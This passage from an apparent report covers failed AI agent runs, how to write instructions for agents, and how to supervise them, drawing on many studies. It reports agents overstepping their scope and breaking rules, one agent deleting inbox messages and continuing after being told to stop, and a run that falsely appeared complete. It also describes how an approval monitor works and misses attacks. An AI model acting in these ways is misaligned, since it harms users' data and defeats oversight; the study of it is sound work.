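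The total money wasted on failures depends on how often an agent fails as well as on the ratio. Gemini CLI spent 88% of its money on bugs it didn't fix. Claude Code spent about 13%, even though each of its failures cost more than one of Gemini CLI's. Qwen Code cost only about 50 or 60 cents an attempt, but it failed so often that each bug it fixed cost $2.17, the same as for Claude Code.

Agents also differed in how they used the extra time. In its failed runs, Gemini CLI made more edits and ran fewer tests, and three edits in a row without a test or a rebuild were more than twice as common as in its successful runs. Claude Code searched more and edited less in its failed runs. Both patterns keep adding text to the context.

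Alier Forment and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about a much simpler job. Their median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, a little over twice the 81,510 used by the median completed run. The agents had to find an issue in an online code repository, create a branch, apply a ready-made correction, save it, propose the change for review, and count the files in a folder. The researchers tested seven harnesses (which they call scaffoldings) and five models on this one task, and checked the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agents' reports.

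That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because only six runs failed and the paper's figures conflict. Elsewhere it gives medians of 170,937 tokens for failed runs and 83,600 for successful ones, but neither version of the failed-run median fits the paper's itemised losses. Three of the six failed runs used fewer than 95,000 tokens each, and the other three used 542,232 between them, so the median failed run can't have used more than about 138,000. On those figures, a typical failed run used at most 1.7 times as many tokens as a typical successful one.

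Token use depended much more on the harness than on whether the run succeeded. Of the seven harnesses, the leanest completed the task with a median of 14,660 tokens and the heaviest with 288,808. One small model finished the task in 17,416 tokens with a minimal harness called Tau. The same model also succeeded with Codex and 44 additional tools, but it made 108 tool calls and used 2.4 million tokens, the most of any of its runs. High token use is a reason to look at a run, but it doesn't show that the run has failed.

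In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) report an equally wide gap on ten tasks that involved finding security flaws in open-source programs. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved all ten for $8.58 with one harness and five for $49.34 with another, so each solution was more than eleven times as expensive with the second. Each harness attempted each task only once, so the exact ratio could easily change on a second attempt, but spending more clearly didn't make up for the second harness's shortcomings.

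### How much of the difference comes from harder tasks

None of these ratios measures how much failure itself adds to the cost. Harder tasks may cause both the failures and the higher cost, as with the long outputs in EVOCODE-BENCH, even if the agents waste nothing.

In the repair study, Nashid and colleagues scored each bug by how different and how scattered the necessary changes were. For all four agents, the bugs they failed to fix had higher scores than the ones they fixed. Claude Code's averages were 0.62 for failures and 0.44 for successes. Its failures cost twice as much partly because the bugs were harder, but the data don't show how much of the difference this explains.

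Holding the task constant removes this problem but leaves others. Alier Forment and colleagues used a single task, but their failed and completed runs came from different mixtures of models and harnesses. A wasteful harness may both make a run more expensive and cause it to fail. Lu and Chen suspect this of two harnesses that cut off old context, which may have forced the agents to repeat their analysis.

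The ranking by Bai and colleagues comes closest to a fair test because it compares runs with the same model, harness and problem. The most expensive runs repeated more of their actions and were no more accurate than cheaper ones, which suggests that some of the extra spending in failed runs is waste. But the researchers sorted the runs by cost, not by outcome, so they don't report how much more an agent spends when it fails at a problem than when it solves the same one, which is the figure a supervisor would most want. Their published run records should include enough problems with both outcomes to calculate it.

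Until there is better evidence, it is reasonable to assume that a failed coding run uses somewhat more computing than a successful one on the same task, with a factor of two as a rough estimate. The fivefold ratio for Gemini CLI comes from one agent working on bugs of unequal difficulty. In all the studies, failing agents seldom gave up early, so nobody can count on a bad run to stop before it wastes much computing.

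A long context may contribute to failure as well as result from it. An agent that has read the same files five times has more irrelevant text in its context at the next step. Bai and colleagues mention research in which longer reasoning amplified distractions, but they didn't test this explanation in their own experiment.

### Bills nobody expected

All these amounts are small for a single run. Bills get large when there are many runs, or runs that last for days, and nobody is checking the spending.

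In August 2026 a chief executive named Jenkins, who builds his own agents, told Fortune (2026) that one of them had run up a bill of about $1,000 in a weekend. He called it "pretty annoying" but said he worried more about how insecure the technology made his employees feel. He didn't claim that the work was useless, so the unexpected bill doesn't necessarily mean that the agent went off course.

In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike gives a first-hand account of a larger case at a start-up. The company had been sending improvements to customers rapidly, with one colleague completing 30 code changes in a day. It kept getting emails about usage above its plan. When Pike added up the week's spending, he found it was $10,000, enough by his estimate to hire a pretty good engineer. The team cut the spending sharply within a couple of days. Here too the agents were doing useful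 work, but the team hadn't compared its value with its price, and might have gone on paying for some time if nobody had added up the bills.

The best-known story of a runaway agent ends with a $47,000 bill. In the usual version, a company set up four agents to research market data, and two of them spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production-Safe Agent Loop* presents the story as fact, as do many warnings about agents.

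Most reports of the $47,000 loss trace back to a single account. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to an article on Medium, which the website Tech Startups picked up in November 2025, adding roles for the four agents that the original didn't mention. Rapid Flow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the engineer who published it as Teja Kusireddy. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* appears to be a repost of the original. It is written in the first person and argues that systems of several agents need dedicated infrastructure. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the company was GetOnStack, which was developing a product to supply that infrastructure. ZenML warns that the account is promotional.

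The figures don't add up either. The weekly costs in the story are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which come to $25,658 and leave the remaining $21,342 unexplained. The retellings also differ on how the team discovered the loop. In the reposted account, the team watches the bill climb from week to week. In Rapid Flow Automation's version, the team discovers the bill on a dashboard, and in Anhaia's, it arrives with the monthly invoice.

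The story could still be true, because the amounts are technically possible. At $3 per million input tokens without caching, $18,400 a week would pay for one request of 168,000 tokens, the size of the context at step 80 in the earlier example, about every 17 seconds. But the only source is a company that had something to sell, and no independent confirmation has appeared, so the story shouldn't serve as evidence of how often such loops happen or what they cost.

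freeCodeCamp's tutorial pairs it with a second story, in which Claude Code got caught in a loop in July 2025 and spent between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours. An estimate whose upper end is three times the lower one doesn't look like a figure from an invoice, and this story is equally unconfirmed. The well-attested cases are more modest, at $1,000 for a weekend and $10,000 for a week. In both of them, people learned of the cost after they had incurred it.

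### Costs that don't appear on the bill

Computing is often the cheapest part of a failure. Suppose the manager's agent adopts the email rule and finishes in 20 steps. At the prices in the first table, the reading costs 34 cents. The agent doesn't loop or get stuck, so neither the cost nor the length of the run would prompt her to check it. If she notices the mistake the same afternoon, she can restore the old table. After a month, though, the firm will have added new orders and corrected addresses in the merged list, and restoring the old table would erase those changes. Somebody would then have to separate the customers by hand and work out which of the two restaurants placed each order.

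Failures that raise no error also occur in tests. In one of the runs that Alier Forment and colleagues repeated, the Tau harness with a small model never created the branch or applied the correction, but it proposed the change for review anyway and counted the files correctly. It made eight tool calls, reported no error and ended normally. The researchers caught the failure by inspecting the repository, since the run's token count was unremarkable.

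A failed run can also leave the work in a worse state than before. Nashid and colleagues counted the failing tests before and after each repair attempt. Codex and Claude Code each reduced the number by about two on average. Qwen Code increased it by 1.5 and Gemini CLI by 2.1, so a developer who accepted their changes without checking would have had new faults to fix as well as the old one. The worst Qwen Code run added 543 failing tests, and the worst Gemini CLI run added 488. Claude Code fixed 93% of the bugs, and only 7 of its 404 attempts increased the number of failing tests, but one of those added 80.

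The researchers ran those projects' tests after every attempt, and the tests exposed the damage immediately. In ordinary work, the check may come days later, after other people have built on the faulty change. The study doesn't measure that delay.

Sometimes a run off course leads to a wrong conclusion. While preparing their comparison, Alier Forment and colleagues entered a credential's name instead of its value in the settings of one harness, so GitHub refused every request that the agent made through its special tools. The agent still did part of the task, at an ordinary-looking cost and with no error in the record. The only clue was in its closing message, which mentioned the unfilled setting.

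The researchers first counted this as a failure of the method under test. The run was expensive, and including it made more than 40% of the money spent on that method seem wasted. After they corrected the setting, the agent completed the task in all three repetitions and the share fell to 12.9%. They found the mistake before publication because they read the closing message. If they hadn't, the computing bill would have been the same, but the paper would have blamed the method for a fault in the settings and reported a figure three times too high.

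## Giving instructions the agent will read as meant

The manager typed "remove duplicate customers and rerun the monthly report". One more sentence would have kept the agent from adopting its email rule, but it is hard to know in advance which sentence an agent needs.

### What developers do before a run

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise programming agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. Sixteen used agents at least several times a week.

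The researchers describe four forms of oversight work. In "a priori control", the developer sets boundaries and standing instructions before handing over any task. In "co-planning", developer and agent work out the approach to a particular task together. "Real-time monitoring" happens during the run, and "post hoc review" happens after it. The interviewers asked separately about the periods before, during and after a run, so the grouping partly reflects their questions.

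All the developers thought agents needed constraints, but they put very different amounts of work into setting them. One kept a file of basic instructions in each project and called it his most important asset. Another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. A third developer used the default settings and had hardly looked at the other options. Most relied on the wording of each request, although the more experienced argued that standing instructions largely determine the quality of the work. Several felt they had little control over what an agent did. One used an agent that another team had set up, and couldn't choose its model.

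These interviews show what developers do and why, but not whether it works. To find out which omissions do the most harm, researchers have to leave out details deliberately and compare the results.

### The result, the limits and the context

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 48 practical tasks, such as setting folder permissions and reporting on access logs. They wrote a full instruction for each task, then wrote other versions in which the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the work and kept to the rules in the full instruction.

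| Instruction | Finished the work | Kept to the rules | Succeeded | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
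| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

A vague goal cut the success rate by two thirds. In one task, the researchers replaced a request for an exact line count with a request for a suitable summary, which an agent can satisfy in many ways. Some of the drop comes from the test's design, because nobody answered the agents' questions and a run counted as unfinished if the agent sensibly stopped to ask. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised the success rate with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%, still less than half the rate with full instructions.

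The manager should therefore begin with the result she wants and a way to check it:

> Merge duplicate rows in the customer table and rerun last month's report from the merged table. Treat two rows as duplicates only if both the email address and the postal address match. If only one matches, leave the rows unchanged and list them separately. Run the report before and after the merge, and check that total sales are the same.

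The first sentence rules out hiding the duplicates in the report without changing the table. The second stops the agent from merging the two restaurants. The third keeps the customer who changed her email address from going unnoticed. The last catches a report that silently drops the orders of deleted customers.

Missing constraints are harder to notice. The agents finished as many tasks without them as with full instructions, so someone who saw only the finished work would have had no reason to suspect a problem. But every run that finished the work broke at least one of the missing rules. The resulting 0% success rate isn't a fair measure of the agents' judgement, because the tests held them to rules that nobody had given them, and the researchers had supplied tools that would break those rules. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) also found that agents across different models and products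 overstepped when harmless instructions for operating software left the target or the permitted scope open.

Agents seldom ask about constraints, so Huang and colleagues advise users to state them before anything else. The manager adds:

> Work only in the copy of the folder I've given you. Don't edit the report script, and change nothing in the orders table except customer numbers. Don't send the report to anyone.

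This protects the original table and rules out altering the script to make the sales totals agree, tidying up the order records, and sending a faulty report to the bank. But Tang and colleagues found that agents often break stated rules, so she should give the agent a copy of the table and no access to the original or to her email. Rules that apply to every task, such as the one about sending reports, belong in the file of standing instructions.

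Vague context increased token use the most, by 69% over full instructions. In a sales-report task, for instance, Huang and colleagues replaced the name of the authoritative data source with a reference to the "available" sources. They suggest the extra tokens went on finding and comparing candidates.

An agent can discover some context for itself. The manager needn't explain that orders carry customer numbers, because the agent will see this when it opens the table. It can't learn from the folder how the firm's invoices work, or why customers share an email address:

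> Keep the older of the two customer numbers, because our invoices use it, and move the other row's orders to it. Some of our customers share a bookkeeper and so have the same email address.

Without the first sentence, the agent might keep the newer number and break the link to past invoices, or delete a row and leave its orders without a customer. The second gives the reason for the matching rule, which should help the agent in cases the rule doesn't quite fit.

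### Smaller parts and a plan

One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed stopped leaving whole projects to an agent because it would make an important technical decision in one part, forget it hours later and decide differently in another, so the parts didn't fit together. He and others now divide the work into small pieces with few side effects that they can test separately. A small piece leaves the agent fewer decisions to make, and the developer has less to review or undo if one of them is wrong.

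The customer task divides easily:

> Work in three parts: list the pairs, merge them, then run the report. After merging, check that every order still belongs to a customer, and stop if one doesn't.

If the agent deletes the rows before moving their orders, this check reveals the error while the cause is still obvious. Otherwise, the error would first appear as an unexplained difference in the sales total.

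Many of the developers also drafted a plan with the agent and then challenged it. For example, they asked why it used two components instead of one, or told the agent which of several valid approaches to use. When explaining didn't work, one developer wrote the few central lines of code himself and let the agent build the rest around them. The developers considered this effort worthwhile because a design is easier to change than finished code.

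The developers often found it difficult to judge in advance how much detail a task would need. One felt she was over-explaining when she specified the programming language, which seemed obvious to her. Others had seen agents misread a goal or overlook a constraint because the plan said too little. One compared the problem to describing a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may build exactly that journey, although the program needs a setting for the length of any break.

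Two of their comments together suggest a rough rule. A brief request is enough when a task has a well-known standard solution, such as sorting a table by name. But the agent needs the full background when the right choice depends on the company's particular circumstances, as in deciding whether two restaurants are one customer.

The interviews provide only weak evidence that planning improves results. Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't compare planned runs with unplanned ones, and the developers usually gave agents small tasks that took less than about a minute. Their employers also gave them generous token allowances, so they had little reason to track usage. Even with an approved plan, the agent may not follow it.

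For the manager, the main benefit of a plan is that she can see cases she didn't think of:

> Before you change anything, show me your plan and the list of pairs, and wait for my answer.

Suppose the list includes a hotel and its bar, which share an owner, an email address and a street address but receive separate invoices. Her rule would merge them. She couldn't easily have foreseen this, but she recognises the names at once and replies:

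> Keep rows apart if the names belong to different businesses.

### Asking instead of guessing

Even carefully written instructions may not cover every case the agent meets. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps if the agent can then ask questions. They had a model reduce the descriptions of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified to summaries too vague to work from. Agents received either the full description, the summary alone, or the summary and access to a simulated user who knew the missing details.

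Asking questions let agents solve up to 74% more problems than they did with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with full descriptions, while the older Llama 3.1 reached only 54% of its own. However, the test's instructions required the agents to ask, and the simulated user was always available and knew which files needed changing. Asking also didn't shorten the runs. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps with questions and 65 without.

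The agents often didn't ask clarifying questions when left to decide for themselves. In a separate test, the researchers gave them either a full description or a summary and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions for 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessary ones for 8% of the full descriptions. A stronger prompt, saying that success depended on having all the relevant details, reduced these figures to 18% and 3%. But the same prompt caused Claude Sonnet 3.5 to ask unnecessary questions for 36% of the full descriptions, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any prompt.

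Newer models still have this problem. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) used data-analysis tasks like the manager's. An original task might ask the agent to predict the column "count" in a table of bicycle rentals. In the vague version, the agent had to predict the "value", and the table contained two equally plausible columns, "val_1" and "val_2". In a third condition, the agent could ask one question before it began. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and cover 51 such tasks.

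| Model | Score, full instruction | Score, vague | Score, vague with one question | Wrong column, vague | Wrong column, with one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |

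The share of wrong columns in the vague version isn't surprising, since the researchers built the false column so that nothing in the data would show it was false, and an agent choosing at random would be wrong half the time. It matters more that the agents rarely mentioned having made a choice. At most 4% of any model's final answers pointed out the ambiguity in a way that would have let the user correct it.

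Asking one question recovered most of the lost score for every model. Stoisser and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what asking can achieve, because the simulated user always answered truthfully. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), success fell from 75–89% with complete information to 4–24% when agents had to judge for themselves whether they needed help. One mid-sized model improved when trained on the quality of its questions, so later models may do better.

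Telling an agent to ask whenever it is unsure can lead to needless questions. When Stoisser and colleagues encouraged questions, agents also asked about tasks that were already clear. On the column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style. When the prompt discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro still asked about 94% of the vague column tasks and none of the clear ones. But in a second set of tasks, where the missing detail was how the result would be scored, GPT-5.4 never asked and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of cases. The right wording thus depends on both the model and the kind of detail that is missing, and a manager can't be expected to know either.

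A needless question costs little in computing. Even if the cache expires during the wait, rereading the context at step 20 of the earlier example costs only about 14 cents. The interruption and delay matter more, since an agent that asks about column widths at noon may do nothing until the manager returns from lunch. None of these experiments measured how long a real person spent answering.

Better questions reduce this burden. In tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained about as much information with an average of four questions per problem as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. Claude explored the project first and asked only about what it couldn't find, while Qwen also asked about details that were in the code.

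An agent shouldn't explore for too long, though. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from tasks and supplied it at set points during the run. On short tasks with 6 to 20 actions, at least one of three attempts succeeded 80% of the time when the agent had the complete goal from the start. The rate was 78% when the missing part of the goal arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths, and 40% when it never arrived. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually and helped until about halfway.

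The effect was much weaker on other tasks. On longer office tasks, the timing of information about the goal made no reliable difference, and on programming tasks even very late information helped. The abstract's claim that information after the midpoint is worse than none is therefore too strong. Still, agents tend to delay their questions, and there is little to gain from doing so. In 100 office-task sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52, on average 43% of the way through, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average 50% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash asked in none.

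The manager has already told the agent to wait for her answer before it changes anything, which is a natural time for questions. For anything that comes up later, she adds:

> If these rules don't settle a case that affects which rows you merge, ask me before you go on. Choose file names and layout yourself.

The first sentence tells the agent not to invent another rule like the email match. The second should prevent most of the questions about style. Agents respond unevenly to such wording, so neither sentence is certain to work. She should therefore read the list of pairs even if the agent has no questions.

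### Whether full instructions cost as much as the work

The request has grown from 8 words to about 200. One objection is that someone who can describe a task this precisely has already done most of it, and some of the developers had similar doubts. One wondered at what point guiding an agent takes more effort than the agent saves. Another said that writing a coherent prompt is like constructing a story, with every "if this happens, do that" in its place, and that people try to do it in 15 seconds.

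Whether the objection holds depends on how often the agent will apply the same decisions. Suppose the manager needs 15 minutes to write the instruction and 3 seconds to check each pair, while merging a pair by hand and moving its orders takes her 2 minutes. For 120 pairs, she spends 21 minutes with the agent or 4 hours by hand. For 8 pairs, the two methods take about the same time, and for fewer, working by hand is faster. These figures are invented, but writing an instruction takes roughly the same time for 10 pairs as for 1,000, and she can reuse most of it next month.

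She would have to do much of this thinking even if she merged the rows by hand, since she would still have to decide whether the two restaurants were one customer. Writing the rule in advance is harder because she hasn't seen the cases yet, but the list of pairs lets her decide some of them once she sees them. She can also leave out of the instructions whatever the agent can find in the folder.

The objection is stronger when every case needs a different judgement. If the manager had to phone each customer to find out whether two rows belonged together, no general rule would save her the calls. The objection also holds for small programming changes, where describing a correction exactly can take longer than typing it.

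No study discussed here has measured how long people take to write better instructions, so it is unknown when the extra time stops being worthwhile. Even with complete information, agents in the tests by Huang and colleagues failed in almost a quarter of runs, although a five-minute time limit may explain some of those failures. The manager's 15 minutes would make a good result much more likely, but she would still have to check it.

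## Choosing how closely to supervise

The manager's instructions make the agent stop once, to show her its plan and the list of pairs. Her tool's settings determine how much else the agent may do without asking. She could approve every command, watch and interrupt, leave the checking to a second model, or let the agent run unattended and look at the result afterwards.

### Five supervision regimes

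Under the strictest supervision, the agent asks permission before every action that could change something. This was the default for most Claude Code users until August 2026. The agent asked before each file change and command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out.

A person who reads each request can stop a deletion before it happens. But she judges one action at a time, and a run can go off course through a series of actions that each look reasonable. The request may also lack the information she needs to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and in 31 of them an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the harm. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits everything the script contains.

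Approving every step also takes time and attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background took about eight seconds to answer each of 18 approval prompts. At that pace, approving every step of an 80-step run takes over ten minutes, and the person has to stay near the screen for the whole run.

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Devin, another programming agent, and Claude Code's planning mode both offer this. A plan also gives the person more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, rates plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things products show users, whereas most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. Reviewing a plan can therefore help the person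 catch a misread instruction or a poor choice of method before the agent has used much computing. It can't reveal mistakes in carrying out the plan, or problems that only appear later.

Checkpoints cover some of that gap. The agent pauses at an agreed point, such as after merging the customers and before running the report, and the person reviews the work so far. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred such pauses to a single confirmation at the end, though this doesn't show that they caught more errors. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers about where they wanted agents to check in. Of these, 65% wanted a pause before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous. Among developers who intervened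 when agents used too much time or money, 63% wanted a pause once usage exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the rest.

In the same survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands. Watching works well for errors that build up over several steps, which a single prompt rarely reveals. It fails when one quick action does the damage or when the person looks away. Even if the person notices a problem, telling the agent to stop may not work. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and continued after she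 told it to stop.

A second model can handle most approvals. It reads each proposed action and lets it through, blocks it or refers it to a person. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, as do the Auto-review modes in Codex and Cursor. Before Anthropic released auto mode, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built his own prototype. In that prototype, a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

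In Cursor, a blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to proceed. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. These are the company's own early figures, and they don't show how many harmful actions got through. This approach takes little attention and can stop an action that is plainly destructive or outside the task, but it tends to miss work that is allowed and still wrong.

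Under the loosest supervision, the agent runs unattended within limits on time, money and access, and a reviewer checks its work afterwards. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions that Nuro's research agents work overnight and return finished changes for review by morning. Nobody has to watch the run, and the reviewer can judge and test the result as a whole. But the review comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent, and an agent that goes wrong in the first ten minutes may keep using computing all night.

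### How people supervise as they gain experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) is the largest study of how closely people supervise agents, based on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

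Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt.

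That is plausible, but the data have other possible explanations. Anthropic concedes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default at the time steered new users towards approving every action. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. An uninterrupted turn also does not show whether the user was watching and content or had left the room.

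Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. Only the common reasons appear below, so the percentages don't add up to 100%.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
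| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The 17% is the study's closest measure of how often people stop a wasteful run. Multiplying it by experienced users' interruption rate gives roughly 1.5% of turns. But the category includes agents that were slow or had frozen as well as agents that did too much, so the share of runs that people stopped for wasting effort must be smaller, by an unknown amount.

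Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic notes that these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, so a person can't rely on the pauses alone.

The study covers a single provider, and Claude made the classifications. Anthropic compared them with internal data where it could, but its researchers couldn't inspect users' conversations because of its privacy rules. The findings on interruptions come from programming tasks. Anthropic expects the shift from approving each action to watching the agent work to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

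### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and in August that they accepted 97%. It is hard to tell from these rates alone how carefully users review commands, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which is more informative. Plans may give users more to object to, but the gap is also consistent with users reading plans and approving commands without reading them.

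Users' own accounts support this. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% reported reading requests carefully, 21% reported approving them by default and 34% reported becoming less careful over time. One interviewee said the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

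Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Warning people about the risks may therefore do little. All these figures are self-reported by volunteers whom the researchers paid.

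Some people respond to permission prompts by turning them off. In August, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of harmed files.

People might read approval prompts more carefully if they saw only the ones that mattered. Yan's experiment, which had no funding from an AI company, tested something close to this. Each of 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. For another, a model chose in advance which actions needed a person's approval. It chose ten, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. Participants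 in the last group set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Regime | Overstepping actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model refers some actions | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The model flagged all the overstepping actions, but participants still approved 46% of them, compared with 40% when every action needed their approval. Rules didn't help, because participants set 81% of them to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about.

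Some of the approvals were reasonable. When the assistant asked people about calling the airport to confirm the flight, more than 80% agreed, and many travellers would welcome such a call. Far fewer agreed to a public post about the trip. The experiment also involved nobody's real money or messages. It still shows that when a model refers an action to a person, the person may not stop it.

### Auto mode against human reviewers

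Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains how the second model decides which actions to block. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check. Most other actions, such as commands and web requests, go to the model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If the decision is to block, the model reviews the action again with more reasoning. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the model to allow an action, and leaving out the results keeps text that an attacker has planted on a web page from reaching the model.

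An agent may try another approach when an action is blocked, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval.

The March version wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated an earlier remark by the user as permission. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

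In August, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human testers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic says auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Auto mode alone blocked 800 commands and the tester alone blocked 6, so requiring the tester's approval as well would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

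The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is the most direct evidence for approval fatigue, although some of it may come from testers who clicked through prompts quickly, since they would reach 50 sooner.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of this comparison, which it published while making auto mode the default. The testers weren't protecting their own work, and they may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong in a test environment. Developers would probably be more careful with their own projects, but even if they rejected three times as many such commands as the testers did, they'd still approve about 59% of them. The comparison also covers only one kind of error, because the published results leave out how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

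Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use is weaker. A model graded sessions that the company's safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode works better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He asked for more independent confirmation, especially for attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. Later in August, Willison reported that an outside researcher had found an attack that often got past auto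 mode, and repeated his advice to isolate agents from the rest of the computer.

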